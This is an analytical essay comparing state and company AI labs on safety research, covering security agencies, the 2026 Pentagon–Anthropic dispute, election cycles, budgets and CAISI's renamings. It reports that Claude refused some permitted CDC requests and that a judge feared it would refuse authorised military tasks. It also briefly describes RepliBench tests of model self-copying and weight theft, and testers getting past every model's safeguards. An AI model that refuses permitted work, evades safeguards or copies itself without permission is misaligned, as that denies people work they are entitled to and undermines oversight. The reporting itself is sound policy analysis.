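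When Microsoft added OpenAI's technology to its search engine in February 2023, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, spoke openly about status. He told The Verge that he wanted people to know "we made them dance", meaning Google. Google had announced its own chatbot, Bard, the day before Microsoft's launch. An advertisement for Bard gave a wrong answer about the James Webb Space Telescope, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Google also had a commercial motive to hurry, because it earns most of its money from search advertising, so we can't tell from this episode how much pride influenced it.

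Money and status usually go together in a company. A laboratory with the best-known model can recruit researchers and raise capital more easily. Founders who have promised to give away most of their wealth may still want to be remembered for building the first superintelligence or making it safe. Shareholders can restrain a founder who wastes money on prestige, but they have little reason to object when that prestige also brings in customers.

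Scientists also want to be first, whoever employs them. Sagan describes how researchers in state weapons laboratories promoted new designs because the work was exciting and brought their laboratories money and prestige. South Africa's nuclear and mining industries championed the country's early explosives programme partly to improve their standing among foreign scientists. A government that took over an AI company would employ many of the same researchers, and they would have just as much reason to want their model to come out first.

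## Influence of defence and intelligence agencies

A government that wants a frontier model so that it can get ahead of a rival will probably give its security agencies a say in the laboratory that trains the model, even if a civilian ministry runs the laboratory. The agencies can influence safety research there without owning the laboratory, by funding the research, vetting the staff, controlling the buildings, classifying the results and taking the useful ones first.

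### How agencies could shape the research

Funders influence which questions researchers study. ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded much early American work on AI with few conditions. In 1969 Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which barred the Pentagon from funding research without a direct link to a military function, and ARPA began asking AI laboratories for projects with a visible military use. A defence ministry that funded a state lab would have more reason to pay for research on whether an enemy could corrupt a model's training data than on whether chatbots make lonely people dependent on them.

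Vetting limits who can do the research and who can read it. An American security clearance normally requires citizenship, and MacroPolo, a think tank, found that 38% of the top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had taken their undergraduate degrees in China. Officials can also withdraw a clearance. In 1949 the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer chaired a committee that advised against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Five years later the government took away his clearance, so he could no longer read the work he had been advising on. The official reasons were his character and past links with communists, but much of his security hearing was about his opposition to the bomb.

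The security that keeps spies out of a site also keeps out visiting academics and ordinary users. Companies learn a lot about misuse from millions of customers who try things no tester thought of. Researchers with an air-gapped model would have to think of those attempts themselves.

Classification can keep a discovery secret for decades. James Ellis, of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, realised around 1970 that two people could exchange secret messages without first sharing a key. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973. American academics rediscovered the idea a few years later and published it, and it now protects most internet commerce. GCHQ did not acknowledge its own discovery until 1997. If a state lab found a better way to detect deception in AI models and classified it, companies would go on selling models without it.

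Agencies may also want to use a discovery themselves before sharing it, even if sharing it would make everyone safer. The NSA found a serious flaw in Microsoft Windows and used it for years to break into foreign computers instead of reporting it. It warned Microsoft only after someone had stolen the attack code. The thieves published the code in April 2017, and the next month a computer worm built with it disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. An agency that discovered how to disable an AI model's safeguards would face the same choice between telling the developer and using the method on an enemy's model.

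### The arguments for and against agency management

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for security-agency management in 2024, in *The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that the American government would take charge of the most advanced AI by 2027 or 2028, probably through contracts and a merger of the leading companies. His main argument concerns theft. Once someone else has a model's weights, the developer's precautions no longer matter, and he doubts that any company could protect them from a determined Chinese effort unless American intelligence helped. In his account, the agencies would vet and monitor researchers, move them to secure rooms and make it harder for them to leave.

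Harris and Harris (2025) interviewed more than 100 specialists for *America's Superintelligence Project* and came to a similar view. They believe Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory. One researcher told them that colleagues jokingly called their employer "the leading Chinese AI lab". Many of their sources are anonymous and they redacted parts of the report, so readers cannot verify much of it.

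Aschenbrenner also argues that companies have commercial reasons to race through the most dangerous period, whereas a government with a secure lead could use part of that lead to slow down. He trusts the special governance structures of AI companies less than the military chain of command, which is checked by courts, the constitution and officers who refuse illegal orders. But he isn't confident that a government project would handle the hard decisions well.

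Security agencies have long experience with dangerous technology. The United States has built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons without an accidental nuclear explosion. Its engineers designed electronic locks to prevent unauthorised use, and its two weapons design laboratories, Los Alamos and Livermore, review each other's work in secret. A state AI lab could copy that arrangement.

The US armed forces have sometimes put other priorities ahead of nuclear weapons safety, even when engineers understood the danger. In 1961 a bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. An engineer at Sandia, a weapons laboratory, later concluded that one simple switch had prevented a catastrophe, but his memo became public only in 2013. In 1974 Sandia formally warned the government that some older bombs were not safe enough to carry on aircraft, yet the air force kept some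 of them on alert until about 1990.

Agencies have also failed to protect secrets. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb while the army guarded the site. The attack code stolen from the NSA is a closer comparison to model weights, because a thief can copy either without removing the original. Agencies would probably protect weights better than most companies do, but they could not guarantee that the weights would stay secure.

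Defence and intelligence agencies would also want to use the models in operations. The Cairo Review reports that press accounts in June 2026 described the NSA using Anthropic's Mythos model to find weaknesses in Chinese networks, presumably for future attacks. The same ability helps defenders repair software. Harris and Harris want a national project to put new capabilities to use quickly in operations against rivals, and to balance research on controlling AI against the need for speed. The need to beat rivals can give agencies as strong a reason to shorten tests as the need to sell products gives companies.

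Secrecy makes such shortcuts harder to catch, because only colleagues with security clearances could check a classified laboratory's research, and most of them would work for the same employer.

### The Atomic Energy Commission

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946 to take control of the bomb away from the army. The commissioners were civilians, but making weapons was still their main job. In 1954 Congress also told the AEC to encourage companies to build nuclear power stations and to protect the public from their hazards. For the next 20 years one agency made weapons, promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety.

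The AEC's weapons work affected what it wanted to know about fallout. It had long assured people near the Nevada test site that they were safe. In the early 1960s Harold Knapp, one of its own scientists, calculated that children there could have received far higher doses of radioactive iodine than the AEC had assumed, mainly through fresh milk. Officials who had worked on test safety opposed publishing his paper because it implied that they had been wrong for years. The AEC published it in 1963 after an internal dispute.

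Promoting nuclear power caused a similar conflict. In 1957 the AEC published an estimate by its Brookhaven laboratory that the worst accident at a power station might kill 3,400 people. It ordered an update in 1964 because companies were planning much larger reactors. One draft gave a figure of 45,000 deaths, and the AEC decided not to publish the results. It released the papers in 1973 under threat of a lawsuit.

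By then engineers had a more specific worry, that if a large pipe broke in a water-cooled reactor, emergency water might not reach the core in time to stop it melting. The AEC was building a test reactor in Idaho to find out, but its head of reactor development, Milton Shaw, gave priority to the breeder, a new design that would produce more fuel than it used. Work on the test reactor fell years behind. In small-scale experiments in 1970 and 1971, most of the emergency water escaped through the break. The apparatus was tiny compared with a real reactor, so nobody could be sure what the result meant.

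The AEC held public hearings on emergency cooling from January 1972. Scientists from its own laboratories testified about their doubts, and some complained that headquarters had cut their research and discouraged them from talking about it. Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, lost his job in 1973 after quarrelling with the AEC and its allies in Congress over reactor safety and which reactors to develop. But the evidence had some effect, and the AEC tightened its cooling rules at the end of that year.

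These disputes damaged public trust in the AEC, but they were only one reason Congress broke it up. In 1971 a federal court ruled that the AEC was making "a mockery" of a new environmental law. After the oil crisis of 1973, President Nixon wanted regulators to license power stations faster, and he thought a separate agency would help. Both the industry's supporters and its critics therefore had reasons to want a split. A law enacted in October 1974 gave safety regulation to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had its own research office, and gave both weapons and reactor development to another agency.

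In cooling tests at the Idaho reactor, which began in 1978, the emergency water worked better than critics had feared. The AEC had been roughly right to be optimistic, but it had put off the experiments that could have shown this. Splitting the AEC did not solve every problem either. Regulators had concentrated on large pipe breaks, but the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979 began with a small leak that confused the operators.

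The AEC is an imperfect test of how security agencies affect safety research, since promoting nuclear power damaged its safety research at least as much as making weapons did. A state lab with nothing to sell would avoid part of this problem. But it would still have a flagship project to defend, as Shaw had with the breeder reactor, and its researchers would depend on the people running that project for funding.

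### Britain's change from safety to security

Britain has moved its AI institute closer to the security agencies but kept it in the science ministry, outside their control. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He said it would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office and planned to work more closely with the government's defence laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ.

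The UK AI Security Institute's work in 2025 suggests a change of emphasis more than a takeover by defence and intelligence agencies. In April it released RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks that test whether an AI model could copy itself without permission, for example by obtaining computing power or stealing weights. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks when it had ten attempts at each task. In July the institute launched a £15 million fund for outside research on alignment. An army might also pay for such work, but the institute published RepliBench and opened the fund to academics around the world.

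In December 2025 the institute published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its testers had found ways around the safeguards of every system they examined, though this took ten minutes on one model and more than seven hours on another released six months later. The report also found that about a third of the British people it surveyed had used chatbots for emotional support, a finding that would be of little use to a security agency. Outsiders still cannot tell which questions the institute stopped asking, or what it tells ministers and GCHQ in private after testing companies' models.

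### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon cleared Anthropic for top-secret projects after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. Anthropic relaxed its usual rules for this work to allow offensive cyber operations, among other things. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without human involvement. These two limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing these limits.

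In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic that it would put Claude on a new internal platform only if the company accepted "all lawful uses". In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put a similar clause in every AI contract. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions, but not its limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to control weapons alone, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. He offered to work with the Pentagon on research to make such weapons more reliable, but it did not accept.

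The Pentagon denied wanting either use that Anthropic had ruled out. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal and that the department did not want weapons that operate without human involvement, according to the radio station WFMD. If the department meant this, the two sides were mostly arguing about who should decide which uses to allow.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that no supplier would have a veto over the Pentagon. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would treat it as a danger to national security by declaring it a "supply chain risk" and cutting it off from government work. Alternatively, he might treat it as essential and use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without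 the two limits.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, but in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) he stressed that Anthropic had been the first frontier company on the government's classified networks and that he wanted AI to help defeat "our autocratic adversaries". President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Claude about an hour before the deadline. Hegseth announced the designation and barred defence contractors from any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. Governments have traditionally applied the designation to firms linked to foreign adversaries, as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* notes.

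The Pentagon relied on two different laws, so Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March.

| | San Francisco | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court | Federal appeals court (D.C. Circuit) |
| What Anthropic challenged | The president's order, the ban on contractors and a designation under a military procurement law | A designation under a 2018 law on supply chain security |
| Ruling | 27 August: mostly for Anthropic | 25 September: for the Pentagon, 2–1 |
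| Main reason | The government had punished Anthropic for its speech | The Pentagon could reasonably doubt that Claude would do what it needed |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government's only justification was a four-page memo, written after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. The government first claimed that Anthropic might have secret access to Claude on military systems, then backed away from that claim. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands, but still argued that it could not trust a company that criticised it in the press. Lin ruled that this was unlawful retaliation, though she accepted that the Pentagon could choose whichever supplier it liked.

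Judge Gregory Katsas of the appeals court in Washington wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered authorised, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but thought they were legally irrelevant. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law did not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

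Katsas's worry has some basis, because Anthropic trains limits into its models. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, until Anthropic fixed the problem. A similar refusal in battle could get people killed. But Lin found no evidence that Anthropic would sabotage its own model, and the company had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

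The dispute was still open in late November. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*), and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) argues in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed panels that sided with the executive.

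Meanwhile the Pentagon has been replacing Claude. It planned to move all its classified AI work to other models by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). Emil Michael, the official in charge of its technology, said on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk (quoted in *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk*, Freedom Bunker, 2026). He argued that a military cannot rely on software that its weapons suppliers are not allowed to use for weapons. According to the same article, the Pentagon kept using Claude in the war with Iran after the talks failed.

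### The restriction on Fable 5

In mid-2026, the government also had Anthropic temporarily restrict Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. Officials suspected a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, but gave no evidence or details. According to The Cairo Review, press reports traced the warning about the jailbreak to Amazon Web Services, the cloud business of Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest shareholders.

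The episode supports part of the argument for agency involvement. A model that is good at finding flaws in software could do a lot of harm without safeguards, and officials were willing to stop a product that its developer considered ready to sell. But outside researchers could not examine the evidence, so they could not judge how serious the jailbreak was or help fix it. The Cairo Review suspects that the NSA took part in the decision. If it did, an agency that was reportedly using a closely related model against Chinese networks also helped decide how much access the public should have.

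Anthropic could at least tell its customers that it disagreed with the restriction on Fable 5. If a state lab had built the model, the restriction would have been an internal decision, and the public might never have heard of it.

### Who can refuse

The director of a state lab would have had far fewer options than Amodei did in February. That director could have objected in private, gone to an inspector general or a committee of Congress, or resigned. Hegseth could then have appointed someone more willing. The government would already have owned the weights, so it could have trained out any limits the old director had set.

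A lawsuit would probably have failed too. In *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment does not protect what public employees say as part of their jobs. Anthropic won in San Francisco largely because the amendment does protect a company's criticism of the government. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting their competitor. Government scientists could hardly do the same in a dispute with their own department. A company that runs a government-owned laboratory under contract has somewhat more protection, but Weinberg worked under such a contract at Oak Ridge and still lost his job.

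But companies also depend on defence money, and most will not refuse it. Hegseth told Amodei that other suppliers had never raised such concerns. By June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). The Pentagon lost a supplier when Anthropic refused, but this did not necessarily stop it from using AI for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons. OpenAI says its own Pentagon contracts rule out both uses, as reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If those terms are as firm as they sound, it is hard to see why the Pentagon could not have accepted Anthropic's.

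Anthropic could afford to lose the contract, which was worth at most $100 million a year, less than the company now takes in every day. The ban on dealing with defence contractors was a much greater threat, because Amazon, Google and Nvidia all sell to the Pentagon and Anthropic cannot train frontier models without suppliers like them. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that Anthropic says it has lost billions of dollars in business, even without losing those suppliers. Its independence depended on a judge as well as on its principles, and a company that relied mainly on defence work might have given in before the case reached court.

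The refusal is still some of the best evidence for the trust premise as applied to Anthropic. No accident had forced the company to act, and it knew the likely consequences. But refusing to let a customer use a model in two particular ways is much easier than refusing to train the next model.

Hegseth also had a reasonable point, because nobody elected Amodei and a company that can veto military decisions might one day veto good ones. Congress could settle the matter by writing the two limits into law. The limits would then bind both the Pentagon, whichever company supplied it, and a state lab.

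## Elections, budgets and changes of government

A later Congress could repeal such limits or stop paying for the lab. In a democracy, the politicians who control a state lab have to win elections to keep their jobs, so they gain from results that voters can see before the vote and lose little from harm that comes afterwards. Elections can also replace them with people who never wanted the lab.

### The political business cycle

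The economist William Nordhaus modelled this incentive mathematically in 1975. Dubois, in a survey of the field, traces the earlier observation of the pattern to Johan Åkerman, who showed in 1947 that short-term economic cycles in the United States had followed the presidential calendar since 1830, but did not explain why. Nordhaus's model supplied a mechanism, and *The Political Business Cycle After 25 Years* (Drazen, 2001) calls it a "pioneering formal model".

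In the model, a government chooses the unemployment rate, *u*, throughout a term that runs from time 0 to an election at time *θ*. Lower unemployment raises inflation, *π*. Voters dislike both, and *g(u, π)* is their satisfaction at a given moment. The government tries to maximise its votes:

V = ∫ g(u, π) e^(μt) dt, from t = 0 to t = θ

Nothing after *θ* counts, and the factor *e^(μt)* gives more weight to recent months before it because voters' memories fade. If *μ* is 0.7 a year, the month before the election counts about twice as much as the same month a year earlier.

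Some of the inflation comes at once, and the rest comes later, as workers and firms begin to expect rising prices and raise what they charge. Late in its term, the government gets the full benefit of low unemployment, but much of the inflation comes after the election. It therefore lets unemployment drop until the vote, and the winner pushes it back up to control inflation.

The evidence that governments time economic booms for elections is mixed. Nordhaus looked at nine countries and found a marked cycle in only three: the United States, West Germany and New Zealand. Later researchers mostly failed to find regular booms before elections, and Drazen argued that they should look at taxes and spending instead. In 1972, American pensioners received a 20% increase in October, a month before President Nixon's re-election, and workers began paying higher contributions in January. Politicians can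 time a benefit increase for an election more reliably than a boom, and the same is true of the launch of an AI model.

Voters also give little credit for prevention, and safety tests are a kind of prevention. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra's *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009) compared American spending on natural disasters with presidential election results. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for preparing for one, although by their estimate a dollar of preparation prevented about $15 of later damage.

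The date of an election could change a minister's decision. Suppose, as an invented example, that skipping some tests adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a serious failure, spread evenly over the next 60 months. The minister gains 2 from an early launch and loses 100 if the failure happens before the vote.

| Months until the vote | Added chance of failure before the vote | Minister's expected loss | Minister's choice |
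|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1% | 1 | Skip the tests |
| 12 | 2% | 2 | Either |
| 48 | 8% | 8 | Run the tests |

If the minister skips the tests, the public faces the full 10% no matter when the election is held. A minister with a conscience, or one who cared about the party's reputation in later elections, would also count some of the harm that came after the vote.

### Announcing before an election

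Politicians can also take credit for a project before they have found the money for it. In 2023 Britain's Conservative government promised £800 million for an "exascale" supercomputer at Edinburgh University, able to do a billion billion calculations a second, and another £500 million for the AI Research Resource, which funds computing power for AI. Labour won the election of July 2024 and shelved both the next month, according to the BBC's *Government shelves £1.3bn UK tech and AI plans*. City AM's *Government cancels £1.3bn in AI funding as spending cuts bite* reports that an earlier £300 million for the AI Research Resource went ahead because that money was already in place.

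Peter Kyle, the new science secretary, told a parliamentary committee that the Edinburgh project "did not exist in the first place" because the Conservatives had never allocated funds to it (Times Higher Education, *Kyle*, 2024). Kyle had an obvious motive to blame the last government, but if he was right, the Conservatives had taken credit for the project before the election and put off funding it until afterwards.

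By then the university had built a £31 million facility for the machine, according to Times Higher Education's *Edinburgh supercomputer cancellation ‘is science’s HS2 moment’* (2024). In *The UK can’t continue its shambolic stop-go approach to supercomputing*, Coveney and Highfield (2024) called for a long-term plan that would survive changes in political mood. In June 2025, ten months after the cancellation, Labour revived the Edinburgh project with up to £750 million and promised about £1 billion to expand computing power for AI, more in total than it had shelved.

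In the United States, Trump's Genesis Mission order gave the Department of Energy until August 2026 to demonstrate its first results, about ten weeks before the midterm elections. That timing may be a coincidence. On 29 September, five weeks before the vote, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", which looks more deliberate. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* describes this as an attempt to improve the technology's image, and cites a Quinnipiac University poll in which 71% of people wanted stricter guardrails on AI and 73% would oppose a new data centre in their community.

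With public opinion like that, a politician might have gained votes by delaying a model. Elections reward politicians for what voters can see them do, and that is not always moving quickly.

### Paying year by year

Most American research agencies need money from Congress every year, so a legislature can end a long project midway without deciding it was a bad idea. The best-known case is the Superconducting Super Collider, an 87-kilometre underground ring in Texas where physicists planned to collide protons. President Reagan backed it in 1987, and in 1989 the House of Representatives voted 331 to 92 to build it.

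The expected cost of the Super Collider rose from over $4 billion to $5.9 billion and then to nearly $11 billion. In October 1993 the House rejected further spending on it for the third time in 16 months, and the Senate gave up trying to save it. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress Pulls the Plug on Super Collider* (1993), workers had built a fifth of it for $2 billion. The government had requested $640 million for another year of construction, and Congress used that money to close the project down.

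An election contributed to this. *Looking Back* (1993), an assessment by the American Institute of Physics from the week after the decision, reports that many new members had arrived in January 1993 after promising to cut spending, and that 81 of the 113 who voted in the key House vote opposed the collider. One newcomer said that a vote against it would "send a message" about waste. Sherwood Boehlert, who helped lead the campaign against the collider, called it "good science" that the country could not afford. President Clinton, who had also taken office that January, signed the bill but called the collider's end "a serious loss" to physics, Deseret News (1993) reported.

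Annual budgeting harmed the project well before the final vote. In *A bridge too far*, Riordan (2016) explains that the project had to compete for money each year and usually received less than it needed, which delayed construction and raised the total cost. Opponents could then point to the higher cost.

The collider's managers also lacked a proper system for tracking costs, and few foreign governments contributed. The Reagan administration had promoted the project as a way to restore American leadership in physics, which gave other countries little reason to pay for it. In early 1993 Clinton's energy secretary wanted him to send Japan a letter asking for $1 billion. His advisers objected that it might weaken American requests for other help, such as aid to Russia, and Clinton never sent it. Better managers might have saved the collider even with annual budgets, but its opponents had a new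 chance to cut its funding every year.

### How CERN kept its collider

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, had some of the same problems with a smaller machine, the Large Hadron Collider. Its estimated cost rose from 2.8 billion Swiss francs in 1996 to more than 4.3 billion in 2009, and dozens of its magnets failed in 2008. The project nevertheless survived, and in 2012 physicists used the collider to discover the Higgs boson, which the American machine was also meant to find.

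Riordan gives much of the credit to CERN's governing council, which represents the member states' ministries and usually works by consensus. The council itself dealt with a large cost overrun in 2001, whereas the director of the American project had to defend his management before Congress.

Three arrangements protected CERN from elections:

- **A treaty.** The member states founded CERN by a convention in 1953 and share its costs roughly according to national income. No single parliament can close it.
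- **Money over several years.** CERN could plan its collider across many annual budgets and borrow to cover a gap, so it did not have to refight the decision to build every autumn.
- **Fixed terms.** The council appoints a director-general, normally for five years, and a national election does not change who holds the post.

Countries can still leave CERN. Spain left in 1969 and returned in 1983. Austria announced in May 2009 that it would leave, and its chancellor reversed the decision within two weeks.

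CERN's approach would be hard for an AI laboratory to copy. CERN does no military work and publishes its results, so its members lose little by sharing them. Governments that want a frontier model for their security agencies would be much less willing to share it. CERN was also slow, taking twelve years from the approval of its collider in 1996 to the first beams in 2008, but the physics did not change in the meantime.

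### A new government and a new mission

A new government may keep a laboratory and its budget but give it different work. President Biden signed an order on AI in October 2023, and the next month his administration announced the US AI Safety Institute, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement laboratory. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal the order, and President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

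The institute continued after the order ended, and it narrowly escaped major cuts that spring, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025). But Wired reported in March that NIST had told its outside partners to stop listing "AI safety" and "AI fairness" among the skills it wanted from them. On 3 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". The name Axios had reported five days earlier still included "safety", so officials may have dropped the word late.

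FedScoop judged that CAISI's main job was "more or less the same", and it continued to test companies' models. The change of government in 2025 therefore damaged CAISI's technical work less than the new name suggests.

CAISI suffered worse disruption in 2026, under the same president. In April the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, after four days, partly because it disliked his former employer, Anthropic, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, though an official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary. The head of NIST then took over as acting director.

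Transformer reports that in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments. The halt was only partial, as CAISI's website lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released that month, and NIST has since published guidance on handling incidents during training and testing.

Trump's September order renamed the centre the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), its third name in 16 months. According to NIST, its duties now include helping to "ensure U.S. dominance" of international standards as well as testing for dangerous capabilities. In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which cited The Information. *Qendra amerikane e sigurisë së inteligjencës artificiale do të raportojë*,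 an Albanian summary of Associated Press reporting, says critics fear that closer ties to the White House could lead officials to soften the centre's findings to suit the industry, while others think the centre might gain influence and money.

CAISI was easy to rearrange because no law defined its job. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that its budget stayed at $10 million for three years. In June 2026, a House committee unanimously approved a bill that would establish the centre in law and double its budget. The bill's Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will eventually need about $100 million. In MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*, he calls it "unhealthy" for every new administration to create its own agency. The centre may soon face new demands from Congress, since Democrats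 take the majority in January 2027. Chamber of Progress, a technology policy coalition, has already asked the new Congress to set AI safety standards (Dille, 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*).

Britain shows that public AI research can survive a change of party without a treaty. Labour kept the AI Safety Institute it inherited in 2024, which now has almost six times CAISI's funding, according to Transformer. It also kept the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which has funded a £59 million programme on mathematical guarantees for AI safety. The 2022 law that created the agency prevents ministers from dissolving it for ten years. The law probably helped, but so did support from both parties. No such law protected the Edinburgh supercomputer, and Kyle said it had no funding.

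### Comparing the deadlines

Company managers have to show results more often than politicians do.

| Event | Who faces it | Usual interval |
|---|---|---|
| A rival releases a better model | Companies and state labs | A few months or less |
| Quarterly results | Companies listed on a stock exchange | 3 months |
| A new funding round | Private companies | Roughly a year |
| A budget vote | American agencies | 1 year |
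| A spending review | British departments | 2 to 4 years |
| A national election | Governments | 2 to 5 years |

Frontier models can change faster than most of these political cycles. GPT-4 stayed at or near the top for about a year after its release in March 2023. Within seven months in 2024, Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 each arguably led on some measure. At that pace, the lead could change more than a dozen times in one presidential term.

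American agencies start planning a budget around 18 months before the financial year begins, so a state lab would have to request chips for models that nobody had yet designed. The money may also arrive late. Financial year 2026 began in October 2025, but Congress did not finish a five-bill package covering areas including defence and health until 3 February, according to Mondaq's *Congress Enacts AI Provisions In Five-Bill Spending Package*. By contrast, Anthropic bought $5 billion of extra computing power, 500 times CAISI's annual budget, at short notice in a single quarter.

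The slow, unprofitable research that Hammond wants from a state lab would need funding that lasts longer than an ordinary annual budget, and companies' models might overtake the lab's several times before the research was finished. Falling behind would matter little for most safety research, but it would matter a good deal for tests of the newest models.

### Which interruption does more harm

Companies that run short of time tend to cut safety work but go ahead with the model. OpenAI, for example, reportedly squeezed the tests for GPT-4o into a week. If a legislature cancels a state lab, however, the training ends along with the safety work.

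Cancellation harms the research more than a late budget does. A team studying how deception develops over several generations of models needs the same methods, records and experienced people for years. It could probably cope with a budget that arrived four months late, but if the lab closed, its members would take jobs elsewhere, and a new government could not easily reassemble them. The Super Collider employed about 2,000 people when Congress ended it, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *SSC Chronology*.

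A company's cut is usually worse for the public than a state's. Fewer researchers lose their jobs, but people start using a model that nobody has tested properly. A state could create the same danger by cutting the research budget while its security agencies kept using the model. A new government that wanted to save money might easily do this, because the agencies would defend a tool they used every day and the researchers would have fewer allies.

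If a state programme is dangerous, ending it abruptly may make people safer. In November 1969, ten months after taking office, President Nixon renounced biological weapons and ended the American programme to develop them. The army destroyed its stocks, but researchers kept working on vaccines and other defences. A new government could likewise stop a state lab from training more powerful models but keep its safety staff to study the existing ones. Arrangements like CERN's would make this harder, since they protect dangerous projects as well as useful ones.

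The Federation of American Scientists suggests giving an enlarged CAISI a five-year authorisation, multi-year funding and an independent review after three years. The same arrangement would let researchers at a state lab plan ahead while giving legislators a regular chance to stop the work. A determined government could still close the lab sooner, but that risk would be worth accepting if the lab were training frontier models.

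Closing one country's programme does not stop the others. After the Super Collider's cancellation, CERN's machine became "the sole candidate" for a new collider of its type, and the discovery was made in Europe. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly expanded its own programme. Nixon's decision to end the American programme was probably right even so, because the United States had nuclear weapons to deter an attack and faced less risk of accidents without its own stocks. A government that closed an AI laboratory might be less confident that it could do without the models, and the laboratory's researchers could take their knowledge to a company or another country.

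The government would also have to make sure the programme had really ended. In 1975 a Senate committee revealed that the CIA had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin, enough to kill thousands of people, despite Nixon's orders to destroy such material. A copy of a model's weights would be easier to hide than the toxin was.

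## Whether public accountability strengthens or weakens the state's case

In 1975, a Senate committee exposed the CIA's store of toxin, and officials had to answer its questions. Supporters of a state lab can cite this kind of oversight as an advantage over a company. But the CIA had kept the toxin for more than five years before the committee heard about it, and accountability may fail in the same way at a secret AI lab.

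### What accountability requires

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens calls an actor, such as an official or an agency, accountable when it has to justify its conduct to a forum, such as a parliament, a court or an auditor. The forum can question and judge the actor, and the actor may face consequences. This definition is narrower than the common use of "accountability" to mean good government in general, and an outsider can check whether it is met.

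An agency that puts documents on a website is transparent, but by this definition it isn't accountable unless a particular forum can question it about them. The consequences can be informal. Many ombudsmen cannot punish anyone, but they often get results because a parliament or minister acts on their findings. Similarly, METR can question Anthropic and criticise it in public but has to rely on others to act.

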